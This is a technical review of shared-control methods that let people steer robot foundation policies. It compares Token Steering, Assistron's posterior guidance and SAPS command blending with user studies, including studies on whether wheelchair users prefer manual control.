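Chan and Kao controlled a Franka arm with π0-FAST, which has these tokens. The user presses a key for one of six directions. A program multiplies the direction by a fixed speed and calculates the joint velocities that would move the hand that way. It extends these velocities over the ten steps of an action chunk and converts them to tokens.

Token Steering then puts only a few of the user's tokens, z̃, into the model's sequence, z. If b is the starting position and w the number of tokens to insert (the injection window),

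zᵢ = z̃ᵢ for b ≤ i < b + w,

and the model generates every other token as usual. Each of these depends on the tokens before it, the camera images, the instruction and the arm's posture. With b = 0, w = 2 and a sequence of 20 tokens, the user supplies the first 2 and the model adds 18. The sequences in the experiments had between 8 and 36 tokens.

To find the best window, Chan and Kao put a bowl under the gripper and four blocks around the bowl. They told the robot to pick up "the block" without saying which one. For one second, they injected tokens to steer the gripper towards one of the blocks, then recorded whether the robot put that block in the bowl. Path efficiency is the straight-line distance to the block divided by the distance the gripper travelled, averaged over successful trials.

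| Tokens injected | Robot chose the intended block | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 0.724 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.663 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.602 |
| 6 | 94% | 0.564 |

One token did little better than the 25% that a random choice among four blocks would give. Two tokens were enough to choose the block every time. More tokens brought no gain in control, and the hand often overshot. An efficiency of 0.564 means the hand travelled 77% further than the straight-line distance, compared with 38% further at 0.724. The success rates are all consistent with 16 trials per window. If there were 16, the drop from 100% to 94% is a single trial, so the steady fall in efficiency is better evidence against large windows.

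The window's position also mattered. Chan and Kao kept the window at two tokens and moved it later in the sequence. The robot chose the intended block in every trial when the window came first, but they report that this fell to 12% at later positions. The robot still picked up a block and put it in the bowl, so the model had largely carried on with its task despite the command.

They conclude that the low-frequency tokens control the direction of the motion. This is plausible, but the test result has another possible explanation. A key press commands a steady velocity, whose higher-frequency coefficients are all zero. The user's later tokens therefore probably contained little information about direction, so they might have had no effect even in a model that relied heavily on later tokens.

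### Whether injected tokens narrow the later choices

The model did not generate the injected tokens and may never have seen a sequence begin with them in training. Chan and Kao therefore checked whether these out-of-distribution tokens make the model produce the same continuation every time. If so, a robot might move towards a block without rotating its gripper to match the block's angle.

They measured this with entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible next token. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. The researchers scattered blocks in 20 arrangements and injected two tokens in each of four directions, making 80 trials.

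Entropy was low for the third token, the first that the model generated itself. It then rose sharply and fell again later in the sequence. The continuations also differed between scenes, so the injected tokens did not cause a lasting collapse.

High entropy does not show that the later choices were good, because an unfamiliar beginning might also make a model spread its probabilities widely. Another test gives stronger evidence. When told to fetch a green cube or a long blue block, π0-FAST always picked up the wrong object. With injected tokens steering it towards the right object, it succeeded every time, although these made up fewer than a quarter of the tokens in each run.

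### Closing a drawer and swapping sponges

Seven people then steered the robot with a keyboard, after up to three practice trials per task. Each key press injected four tokens at a speed of 0.5 m/s.

In the first task, the robot had to put a toy banana in an open drawer and close the drawer. The success rate rose from 10.0% without steering to 72.5% with it, and the median time of successful runs fell from 74 to 42 seconds. Without steering, the robot often pushed the drawer at an angle and jammed it, or could not find it.

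In the second task, the robot had to swap two sponges on separate plates, using a third plate to hold one of them temporarily. π0-FAST has no memory of what it has already moved, so the user had to keep track of the plan. With steering, the score rose from 16.7% to 93.8%, where each of the three moves counts for a third. The robot never completed the whole swap without steering.

Chan and Kao noticed that the robot closed the drawer gently, although the key always requested the same speed. They attribute this to the later tokens, which the model generated with the drawer in view, and expect that the same keys would have slammed the drawer under direct control. They did not test direct control. A person and the model together did much better than the model alone, but the study does not separate how much of that gain came from the model completing the action around the command and how much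 came from having a person there to correct mistakes.

### Treating a command as a noisy measurement

Assistron uses π0.5, a flow-matching model that generates all the numbers in a chunk together, so it has no first token to replace. The user speaks an instruction, such as "put the grape in the drawer", and can correct the motion with a joystick. As in Token Steering, a program converts the joystick command to joint velocities and repeats them over the whole chunk.

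Song and colleagues treat the resulting list of numbers, u, as a noisy measurement of the action chunk that the user wants, a₁. A thermometer may read 21 °C when the room is at 20 °C, and a joystick may similarly ask for slightly more or less than the person intended. Bayes' rule combines the measurement with the model's own distribution of actions:

p(a₁ | u) ∝ p(u | a₁) p(a₁).

Here p(a₁) is the prior, which gives the probability of each action chunk in the current scene before the user gives a command. The likelihood p(u | a₁) is a bell curve centred on a₁, and its covariance matrix Σᵤ sets how much error to expect in the command. The result is the posterior, the same kind of product that stochastic sampling targets when steering a diffusion policy. Song and colleagues took the idea from *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), an earlier shared-control framework for navigation.

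### How a command for one number changes another

In an invented example, an action consists of two numbers. In the model's distribution, each has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so when one is high the other usually is too. The user fixes the first number at 1.

Exact conditioning keeps only the actions whose first number is 1, and the second number in those actions averages 0.8. Partitioned control replaces the first number and leaves the second unchanged, so the second still averages 0.

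The numbers could be the speeds of a hand opening a cupboard door, the first backward and the second sideways. The handle moves along an arc, so the hand has to move sideways as it pulls. With exact conditioning, a user who commands only the backward speed also gets the sideways motion, and the door opens. With partitioned control, the hand may pull straight back and strain the hinge.

Token Steering comes close to exact conditioning when the injected tokens are first in the sequence, because the model generates all the other tokens based on them. If they come later, the model has already generated the earlier tokens and can't adjust them to fit. The model's probabilities may also be unreliable after a prefix that never occurred in training.

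In Assistron, the variances in Σᵤ determine how much authority the user has. A small variance means the command is precise, so the action has to stay close to it, while a large variance leaves more to the model. The table continues the example with exact conditioning and shows the average of each number when the user asks for the first to be 1.

| Variance of the command | User gives no command for the second number | User's command for the second number is 0 |
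|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 and 0.80 | 1.00 and 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 and 0.64 | 0.66 and 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.50 and 0.40 | 0.40 and 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.20 and 0.16 | 0.18 and 0.13 |

The two columns differ because the model chooses the second number when the user gives no command for it, whereas a command of zero is a request to keep it still. As Song and colleagues describe it, Assistron turns every joystick command into a velocity for every joint of the arm, so the user is also commanding joints they never thought about. This makes the system closer to the right-hand column. The more precise Assistron assumes the command to be, the less the other joints can adapt.

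### Why Assistron only approximates the posterior

Assistron adds a guidance term, g, to the model's velocity field at every step between the initial noise (t = 0) and the finished action chunk (t = 1):

g ≈ ((1 − t)/t) (rₜ²I + Σᵤ)⁻¹ (u − â₁), with rₜ² = (1 − t)²/((1 − t)² + t²).

The model's current estimate of the finished chunk is â₁, so u − â₁ is the gap between the user's command and that estimate. I is the identity matrix. The middle factor weakens the push when either the estimate or the command is uncertain. Halfway through generation, rₜ² is 0.5, so the push is 1/0.75 ≈ 1.33 times the gap if the command's variance is 0.25, and 0.22 times the gap if the variance is 4.

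This formula uses two approximations. The first treats the finished chunk as following a bell curve around â₁, with the same variance for every number and no correlations. In the second, Song and colleagues replace the Jacobian with the identity matrix. The Jacobian is a matrix that describes how â₁ would change if each number in the partly noisy chunk changed slightly, and the exact guidance term multiplies the push by it. Calculating it means differentiating through the network at every step, which is too slow for real-time control.

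The Jacobian matters because it contains the correlations between the numbers. With the identity matrix in its place, a gap in one number changes only that number. *Inverse problems with diffusion models* (2025) gives a formula in which the covariance of the clean data, given a noisy version, equals the Jacobian multiplied by the variance of the noise. *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (2026) makes the same connection for the way Assistron adds noise.

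If the user commands only the first number in the example with a correlation of 0.8, then halfway through generation the exact term would push the second number 59% as hard as the first, but Assistron's term would not push it at all. The second number can still move, because the model's velocity field at the next step depends on the changed first number. It will probably move in the right direction, but it is not guaranteed to reach 0.8.

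The identity matrix also makes the early steps too strong. For a single number with a variance of 1, the true Jacobian is about 0.12 at t = 0.1, so replacing it with 1 makes the push about eight times too large. This error disappears by the middle of the process. At t = 0, the formula divides by zero, so a program has to start slightly later or cap the push.

Speed matters because the user is correcting a moving arm. A faster implementation cuts the time the model takes to generate a chunk of actions from 150 milliseconds to about 60. Assistron also adapts a method from *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* so that the arm can carry out one chunk while the model prepares the next. Together, these changes let the system respond to new commands about 15 times a second.

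### When Assistron asks for help

Song and colleagues observed that π0.5 usually moved towards the right object but often failed at the moment of contact, for example by closing the gripper in slightly the wrong place. Assistron therefore asks for help just before the robot grasps or releases something. Two conditions must hold:

- A small network that looks at the wrist camera's image gives a high enough probability that the robot is about to interact with an object.
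- The VLA model's next action would open or close the gripper.

The second condition prevents requests when the hand is only passing near an object. The system prompts the user to take part with a message on a screen and a vibration in the joystick. It suspends the model's gripper command until the user has completed the grasp or release, then returns control to the model. The user can step in at any other time by moving the joystick.

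To train the small network, the researchers labelled every image from the two seconds before the gripper opened or closed as an interaction. On their data of more than 12,000 images, the network had an accuracy of 81.2% and an average precision of 84.5%. Average precision summarises how many of its positive predictions are right across all possible thresholds.

These scores measure how well the network predicts when the gripper will open or close, not whether the model would have failed. Assistron prompts the user for help with easy grasps as well as hard ones. It would never prompt the user at the flower bed, because pouring does not involve opening or closing the gripper. It should at least be easy for users to learn when to expect a prompt, since they can see when the gripper is about to pick something up.

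### Less effort and less trust

Seventeen people new to the system used it to rearrange objects on a table to match a picture. They had to open a drawer, put a grape in it, put an avocado in a box, and put a pen and a tube of toothpaste in two cups. Everyone also tried the task with the joystick alone and with spoken instructions to the VLA model alone, in random order. Each attempt lasted at most seven minutes.

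| | Subtasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken instructions only | 13.7% | Always ran out of time |
| Assistron | 91.3% | 324.5 s |
| Joystick only | 96.3% | 305.9 s |

The joystick alone gave slightly better results than Assistron, which illustrates why Chan and Kao's study needed a similar condition. Song and colleagues attribute the difference to times when the model misunderstood the task and the user had to override it.

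Assistron's main benefit was less work for the user. Participants used the joystick for 41.7% of the time and spoke for another 14.8%, and the robot moved by itself for the rest. Song and colleagues say that this halved the time spent in active control, but if people using only the joystick were active throughout, that time fell from about 306 to 183 seconds, or by 40%. Participants reported significantly less mental and physical effort. They also rated Assistron as quicker, although it took 19 seconds longer on average.

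But participants gave the system significantly lower scores than the joystick for "Trust" and "Wanted". Song and colleagues interpret this as a loss of trust and direct control. The study can't show which part of the system was responsible. Participants may have disliked how the model changed their commands, or they may have been reacting to what it did between commands. In one run, it tried to drop a pen after losing sight of the cup. It also stayed at the drawer after the user asked for the grape, until the user pulled the arm away.

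Song and colleagues also report that people who were slow with the joystick saved the most time with Assistron, with a correlation of 0.762. The correlation is less impressive than it looks because the time saved is the joystick time minus the Assistron time, so a slow joystick run raises both the joystick time and the time saved. Even if the joystick and Assistron times were unrelated and equally spread, the correlation would be about 0.71.

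### Comparing ways to combine the command

A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the posterior. People put a grape in a drawer, and the model helped only while they were moving the joystick. Assistron's guidance produced significantly shorter paths than either linear blending or the joystick alone, and was significantly faster than the joystick alone. Blending can fail when the model has several possible plans and generates one that conflicts with the command, because the average of the two may follow neither. Guidance can move the model towards a plan that agrees with the user.

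Song and colleagues also compared their method with diffusion assistance, a form of biased initialisation that starts from a noisy version of the user's command. Their version of π0.5 generates 32 numbers for each time step, but the robot uses only 8, and the user's command provides values only for those 8. Filling the other 24 with random noise broke the relationships the model had learned between the numbers, and the arm moved erratically. With Assistron's guidance, the typical acceleration was 2.97 rad/s² instead of 12.30, and the jumps between chunks were about a third as large.

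The comparison shows that a model can depend on relationships involving numbers that never reach the robot. It does not rule out setting a few starting values, as *Flow Control* (Kao, Chan and Wang, 2026) does with π0.5. *Flow Control* inserts the command at the start of generation, when all the numbers are supposed to be noise anyway.

### Which motion the user expects

In the invented example, a user who commands only the first number may expect the second to be 0.8 or 0, depending on the task. A user opening the cupboard door probably expects 0.8, even if they have never thought about it, because they want the door to open and anyone who has opened one knows that the hand follows the handle. A user who moves a single joystick axis to line up a camera probably expects 0, because they want everything else to stay still.

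The correlations come from the robot's training, while the user's expectations come from their own experience and from what they have seen the robot do. Suppose the cup-carrying robot slowed down in training whenever its wrist turned quickly, because it was correcting a tilt. Wrist speed and travel speed would then be negatively correlated, so when the owner turns the wrist to pour, exact conditioning would slow the arm in the same action. Partitioned control would leave the travel speed unchanged in that action, so any surprise would come later, if the policy stopped the arm after receiving the tilted state.

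In experiments, real models make similar additions to the user's command. Tang and colleagues steered π0.5 with rough directions and found that its movements also tended to go down towards objects when the gripper was empty and above a table. When the gripper was holding something, the movements tended to rise or head for a container. This helps a user who wants to pick things up, but would hinder one who wants to move the hand over the table without touching anything.

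The effect of a command can also change during a task. Kao and colleagues placed a block on each side of a hole and instructed π0.5 without specifying which block to use. The model picked the right-hand block 85% of the time. When they set one joint's starting value to favour the left for enough of each chunk, the model picked the left-hand block in nearly every trial. The program kept favouring the left after the robot had picked up the block, but the arm still carried it to the right and put it in the hole as normal.

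Kao and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the input matters only while the model has several reasonable options. It helped people who wanted the robot to do its usual job. In their study with 16 participants, success at stacking cups rose from 48.0% to 87.7%. But the key that chose the block had no visible effect a few seconds later, and the user got no warning of when it would stop working. With five blocks touching, the robot picked the right one in only 67% of trials, because it often chose a neighbouring block and then did not respond to further corrections.

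They could overcome this by pushing during generation as well as at its start. One second into a run, the arm always changed direction if they altered the first four of the ten generation steps. To get the same result after three seconds, they had to alter the first eight. They warn that such strong pushes can produce actions that the model would hardly ever generate itself. Song and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in Assistron, which assumes that the user's corrections are actions the model could plausibly produce. They suggest detecting commands that don't fit this assumption and switching to full manual control.

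No participants in these studies were asked to predict how the robot would respond to a command. Having them draw the path they expect beforehand, as suggested for the flower study, would show when people expect the robot to coordinate the other dimensions for them.

A designer could also let the user choose which axes to lock. A button that locks an axis could send a command of zero for it with a very small variance, which gives the result in the top right of the earlier table. The system would send no command for an unlocked axis, so the model could coordinate it with the rest. Assistron would need some changes to support this, because it sets a variance for each joint, and keeping the hand level or moving it in a straight line usually involves several joints at once.

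## Mixing joystick commands with a model's output

Token Steering and Assistron change an action while the model is still generating it. SAPS (Shared Autonomy for Policy Steering) instead combines the person's joystick or keyboard command with the action a frozen policy has already produced. It doesn't need access to the policy's internals, and Zhou and colleagues used it with both π0.5 and a diffusion policy. In many of their tests, the policy was failing because something in the scene had changed, and a brief command from a person brought the robot back to a state the policy could handle. At the flower bed, the person's input moves the robot into a state the policy can't handle.

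### Three rules for the policy's share

For the six numbers that move and turn the robot's hand, SAPS executes αP + (1 − α)U, where P is the policy's action and U is the person's command. When the person gives no command, α is 1. When they do, one of three rules sets it:

- **Takeover:** α = 0.
- **Equal blending:** α = 0.5.
- **Angle-based blending:** α = 1/(1 + exp(−6 cos θ)), where θ is the angle between the two commands and cos θ = (U · P)/(‖U‖‖P‖).

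Equal blending weakens or cancels opposed commands. If the policy moves the hand left at 0.5 and the person pushes right at 0.5, the hand stays still. A full push of 1 moves it right at only 0.25. The angle-based rule avoids this by cutting the policy's weight to about 0.002 when the commands are opposed. The weight is 0.5 when they are perpendicular and 0.998 when they are aligned.

The table shows how far the executed motion turns away from the direction of the person's push, assuming both commands specify the same speed.

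| Angle between the commands | Policy's weight (angle-based) | Deviation from the push (angle-based) | Deviation from the push (equal blending) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.998 | 0° | 0° |
| 60° | 0.95 | 58° | 30° |
| 90° | 0.5 | 45° | 45° |
| 120° | 0.05 | 3° | 60° |
| 180° | 0.002 | 0° | No movement |

Under the angle-based rule, the hand follows a user who clearly disagrees with the policy but barely responds to one who asks for a moderate change of direction. If the user pushes the joystick 60° to the right of the hand's current course, the hand turns only about 2°. If they push it to 120°, the hand turns nearly the full 120°. Under takeover, the hand always moves in the direction of the push.

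The angle-based rule also makes it hard to change the robot's speed. Suppose the policy is moving the hand forward at 0.6 and the person pushes forward at 0.1 to slow it down. The commands are aligned, so the hand continues at 0.6. If the person pulls back at 0.1, the commands are opposed and the hand reverses at about 0.1. The person cannot halve the hand's forward speed with any push along that axis.

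SAPS treats the gripper separately and closes it if either the person or the policy commands it. This prevents the person from accidentally dropping an object the policy has grasped. But as the formula is written, the person also can't release an object while the policy is commanding the gripper to close, even under takeover.

Averaging can cause collisions too. Suppose a flowerpot is straight ahead, and the policy steers 45° to the left while the person steers 45° to the right. Either route is safe, but the commands are perpendicular, so both kinds of blending send the hand straight into the pot. Under the angle-based rule, the hand follows the policy round the left if each steers only 30° away from the pot, and the person round the right if each steers 60° away. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) describes a proof that a weighted average can turn two safe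 commands into a collision, and warns that it is hard to predict when this will happen. In the simulations for *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020), such collisions happened even when the simulated person steered almost perfectly. SAPS doesn't estimate safety or contact, so the person has to avoid these collisions.

### Bringing the policy back to familiar states

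In one simulated LIBERO task, the robot had to put a packet of cream cheese in a basket. Zhou and colleagues moved the packet 8 to 29 cm from its position in training. π0.5 did worse the further they moved it, and often reached near the old position. When the packet had moved by at least 15 cm, π0.5 succeeded in 22.9% of runs on its own. With a person's help, it succeeded in 87.9% under equal blending and 90.0% under the angle-based rule.

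The person didn't have to teach the policy to grasp. Once they had pushed the gripper close to the packet, the scene around it looked much as it did in training, so the policy could complete the grasp. The same thing happened when Fang and colleagues had an AI agent hand control of the arm to the policy close to the grasp point.

A broader test used ten tasks from LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO with altered scenes and instructions. In some tasks, two objects had swapped places. In others, the goal had changed, so that a white mug had to go on the right-hand plate instead of the left.

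| Method | Success | Average time | Share of time with human input |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 15.0% | 30.7 s | 0% |
| Equal blending | 92.6% | 11.1 s | 10.8% |
| Takeover | 93.2% | 13.2 s | 11.7% |
| Angle-based blending | 97.4% | 13.0 s | 30.0% |
| Teleoperation | 98.8% | 46.0 s | 100% |

When a person gave input only about a tenth of the time, the policy went from failing most runs to completing most of them. Teleoperation was slow because the operator had to judge depth from camera images. The differences between the three rules are harder to interpret because the operator used a gamepad for the angle-based rule and a keyboard for the other two. A thumb resting on a gamepad stick may send small commands for longer than a finger tapping a key, which could explain some of the extra input.

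On a real Franka arm, π0.5 put a marker in place in 50% of runs, closed a drawer in 25% and opened a cabinet in 5%. Angle-based blending raised these rates to 100%, 100% and 95%. But the operator succeeded every time by teleoperation alone, so a policy could only save them time or effort. Both kinds of blending saved time on the marker task but made no significant difference to completion time on the other two. Depending on the task, the operator still gave commands for 49 to 69% of the run.

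One person, who had never controlled a robot before, did all the LIBERO, LIBERO-PRO and real-arm runs. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that using the system requires little or no experience. But with 25 runs per task and method, LIBERO-PRO alone required 1,000 runs with human input, so by the end the operator must have known well how π0.5 tended to behave.

### Results from only two operators

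A second operator, who had controlled robot arms before, did the comparison with ITPS and DynaGuide described below. Zhou and colleagues leave tests with more people to future work, so it is unclear how well newcomers would do with each rule.

Equal blending may be the hardest rule to learn. On the real arm, the operator closed the drawer in only 16 of 20 runs with equal blending, but succeeded every time by teleoperation. An experienced operator may know when the policy's output will oppose a command, and either push the joystick harder or wait until the policy is moving the arm the right way. A new operator may push against the policy and see the arm hardly move.

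Takeover may be easier for newcomers because they can predict what the arm will do while they are pushing the joystick, though they still have to guess what the policy will do when they let go. Zhou and colleagues did not test takeover on the real arm or measure how well the operators could predict the policy's next move.

Such measurements are rare in this field. In *Shared Control/Autonomy*, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026) reviewed 195 papers on shared control from 2020 to 2024. Among studies with more than two participants, the median was 10, so SAPS had far fewer operators than a typical user study. The most common measure was the NASA Task Load Index, a workload questionnaire, and success rate, completion time, effort and tracking error were also common. None of these directly measures whether people knew what the robot was about to do.

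### Comparison with ITPS and DynaGuide

Zhou and colleagues also compared angle-based blending (SAPS) with ITPS and DynaGuide, two methods that steer a diffusion policy while it generates its actions. On short simulated tasks, such as lifting a block or pressing a button, the policy alone succeeded 45% of the time. Success rose to 66% with ITPS, 80% with DynaGuide and 93% with SAPS.

This does not show that averaging two commands is a better way to steer a policy, because a live operator was correcting the robot in SAPS. DynaGuide reached its 80% with no human input during its runs. With SAPS, the operator gave commands 79.8% of the time, and whenever they clearly disagreed with the policy, the robot did almost exactly what they asked, so some of these runs may have been close to teleoperation. A test of teleoperation alone on the same tasks would show how much the policy contributed.

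ITPS is a fairer comparison, because its operator was active 75.5% of the time. Zhou and colleagues argue that this separates the method's effect from that of having a person present. But operators could only indicate a target position in ITPS, while in SAPS they could move and turn the hand directly to correct a bad approach. The ITPS runs also applied guidance at every denoising step, whereas in Wang and colleagues' block-stacking test, one version of guidance produced far more workable plans when it stopped halfway through denoising.

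In a harder test, π0.5 had to complete five simulated tasks in a row. On its own, it completed 91.3% of the tasks it attempted. ITPS lowered this to 89.4% and DynaGuide to 85.6%, while SAPS raised it to 94.9% with human input only 13.7% of the time. Zhou and colleagues suggest that when a policy is usually right, a steering signal that doesn't target its mistakes is more likely to spoil a good action than fix a bad one. An operator can wait for a mistake before intervening. With SAPS, the robot completed all five tasks in 23 of 30 sequences, compared with 19 for the policy alone, so the benefit for whole sequences is still uncertain.

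### When the person wants a different task

In all of these tests, the person wanted something close to what the robot had been trained to do, and the policy's skills still suited the task. For example, the packet was in the wrong place, or the mug had to go on the other plate. None of the tests covered a task that conflicts with the training, such as watering flowers with a robot trained not to spill.

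We can use the earlier numbers to work out what SAPS would do there. Each action lists speed along the bed, upward speed and wrist turn. When the cup begins to tilt, the policy's action is (0.6, 0, −0.4), and the owner asks for (0, 0, 0.8). Later, the policy's action changes to (0, 0, −0.9), which stops the movement along the bed and turns the wrist more strongly to level the cup.

| Rule | As the cup begins to tilt | After the policy halts |
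|---|---|---|
| Takeover | (0, 0, 0.8) | (0, 0, 0.8) |
| Equal blending | (0.3, 0, 0.2) | (0, 0, −0.05) |
| Angle-based blending | (0.02, 0, 0.76) | (0, 0, 0.80) |

With takeover or angle-based blending, the robot pours nearly all the water in one place. With equal blending, it starts to pour along the bed, but then slowly turns the cup upright while the owner is still trying to tilt it.

A more cooperative policy would solve only part of the problem. Suppose it kept moving along the bed and left the wrist alone, with an action of (0.6, 0, 0). This is what the owner wants, and the two commands don't conflict. But because they are perpendicular, both kinds of blending halve them, and the robot executes (0.3, 0, 0.4). The angle between two commands isn't enough to tell whether they conflict or just control different movements. Setting a separate weight for each kind of movement, as Smith and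 colleagues do, would help.

The owner could also use the joystick for both movements, but then the policy would contribute nothing.

### Preferring control to better results

Zhou and colleagues think SAPS is promising for robots that assist people with disabilities. But several studies have found that some people prefer to control such robots themselves, even when sharing control gives better results.

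In *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, Kim, Knudsen and colleagues tested a wheelchair-mounted arm with people who had spinal cord injuries. According to Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, participants compared manual and fully automatic control over three weeks. Automatic control took much less effort, but participants were, on average, more satisfied with manual control at the end.

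In *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users*, Styler, Deng and colleagues (2024) had ten people use a robotic arm to pour popcorn kernels into a jug and put on its lid. Each person tried three ways of controlling the arm. In the first, they moved it roughly into place and tapped a screen to start automatic actions, which took 328 seconds on average. In the second, they did everything by joystick, which took 940 seconds. In the third, they could ask a researcher, who played the part of the robot's software, to take over whenever they liked. Seven people preferred the joystick, three preferred asking for help, and nobody preferred the automatic actions.

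Participants said using the joystick made them feel independent and gave them a sense of accomplishment. One explained that although the robot's hand did the work, "my hand is on the joystick". Some still liked the idea of automatic help as a backup for days when they were tired or ill. The study probably overstates how much people in general prefer manual control. It took place at a sporting event for veterans in wheelchairs, which attracts competitive people, and most participants had better use of their arms than typical owners of such robots. Participants also always tried the automatic actions first, so they knew the task better by the time they used the joystick.

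In the same group's next study, *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users* (Styler, Deng and colleagues, 2025), preferences were more evenly split. Of 12 wheelchair users, six preferred shared control, five the joystick, and one had no preference. Shared control was faster and more successful, and it took less effort. In *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025), people drove a telepresence robot either by sharing control with it or by switching between manual and automatic driving. Performance was similar, and those who preferred switching often said it gave them more control.

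People also differ in how much help they choose when they can adjust it. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) let 17 people try several levels of assistance and then ask for more or less until they were satisfied. In 7 of 34 rounds, participants were slower at their chosen level than at the maximum level, which they had already tried. But the four participants with spinal cord injuries tended to ask for more help in their second round, while the others asked for less. The preference for control may therefore weaken when manual control is difficult.

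Part of the preference may come from mismatched expectations. In one leading theory, people's "sense of agency", the feeling that their actions cause what happens, weakens when the result of an action differs noticeably from what they expected. Sheidlower and colleagues define surprise in a similar way. Collier and colleagues tested this theory with 24 people who used a joystick to reach for a small can while a program blended their commands with a straight path towards it. As the program's weight rose from 0 to 1, people's paths became shorter but their sense of agency fell.

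Collier and colleagues suggest estimating this loss during use from the angle between the person's command and the executed motion. By that measure, angle-based blending in SAPS would feel worst during moderate disagreements, when the robot moves about 60° away from the person's push. The estimated loss under takeover would always be zero. The measure assumes that people expect the hand to follow the joystick exactly, but the user opening a cupboard door expects some sideways motion they did not command.

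The wheelchair users who wanted to do the task themselves might still choose the joystick over the robot, even if they could predict its every movement.

### Deciding when control should change hands

SAPS gives the person control as soon as their command exceeds a tiny threshold, however briefly they push. In *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) study when the benefits of switching control outweigh the drawbacks. In their model, Flip-Team, either the person or the robot has full control at any moment.

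Suppose the robot has control, and let Δ be how much better the rest of the task would go if the person took over. Taking over carries a penalty h for the person, for example in attention, and there is a further penalty a if the robot has to prepare a handover. The model also includes the probability p that the person overrides the robot when the plan calls for it, which could be low if they are tired or trust the robot too much.

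| Choice | Expected benefit |
|---|---|
| The robot keeps control | 0 |
| The person overrides the robot | pΔ − h |
| Both agree to a handover | Δ − h − a |

With h = 0.3, a = 0.2 and Δ = 0.6, an agreed handover has a benefit of 0.10. If p is 0.7, relying on an override is slightly better, with a benefit of 0.12. If p is 0.4, the override's benefit falls to −0.06, so the robot should arrange a handover instead. An override can be the best choice only if p is at least h/(h + a), which is 0.6 here. The paper's printed switching conditions don't quite match these costs when p is low. Under those conditions, with p = 0.4, the robot would arrange a handover once Δ exceeds 0.33, although a handover costs 0.5.

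Banik and Hovakimyan tested the model on a simulated drone that had to descend to a set height, with one control program standing in for the person and another for the autopilot. Flip-Team's total cost was 40.5, compared with 43.2 when the simulated person flew throughout and 45.6 when the autopilot did. A simple rule that switched to the person whenever the height and speed were too far from their targets had a total cost of 55.3, higher than when either program flew throughout. The researchers chose the values of p themselves, but for real use they suggest estimating p from how often the person has overridden the robot at the same point in earlier runs.

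Such a count would not show why the person stepped in. Flip-Team assumes that the person and the robot share one objective, so Banik and Hovakimyan suggest that if p stays high, the person may be intervening too much and the designer could try to build the person's trust in the robot. The owner at the flower bed overrides the wrist on every run because they want the water to come out, and more trust in the robot's ability to carry a level cup would not change that.
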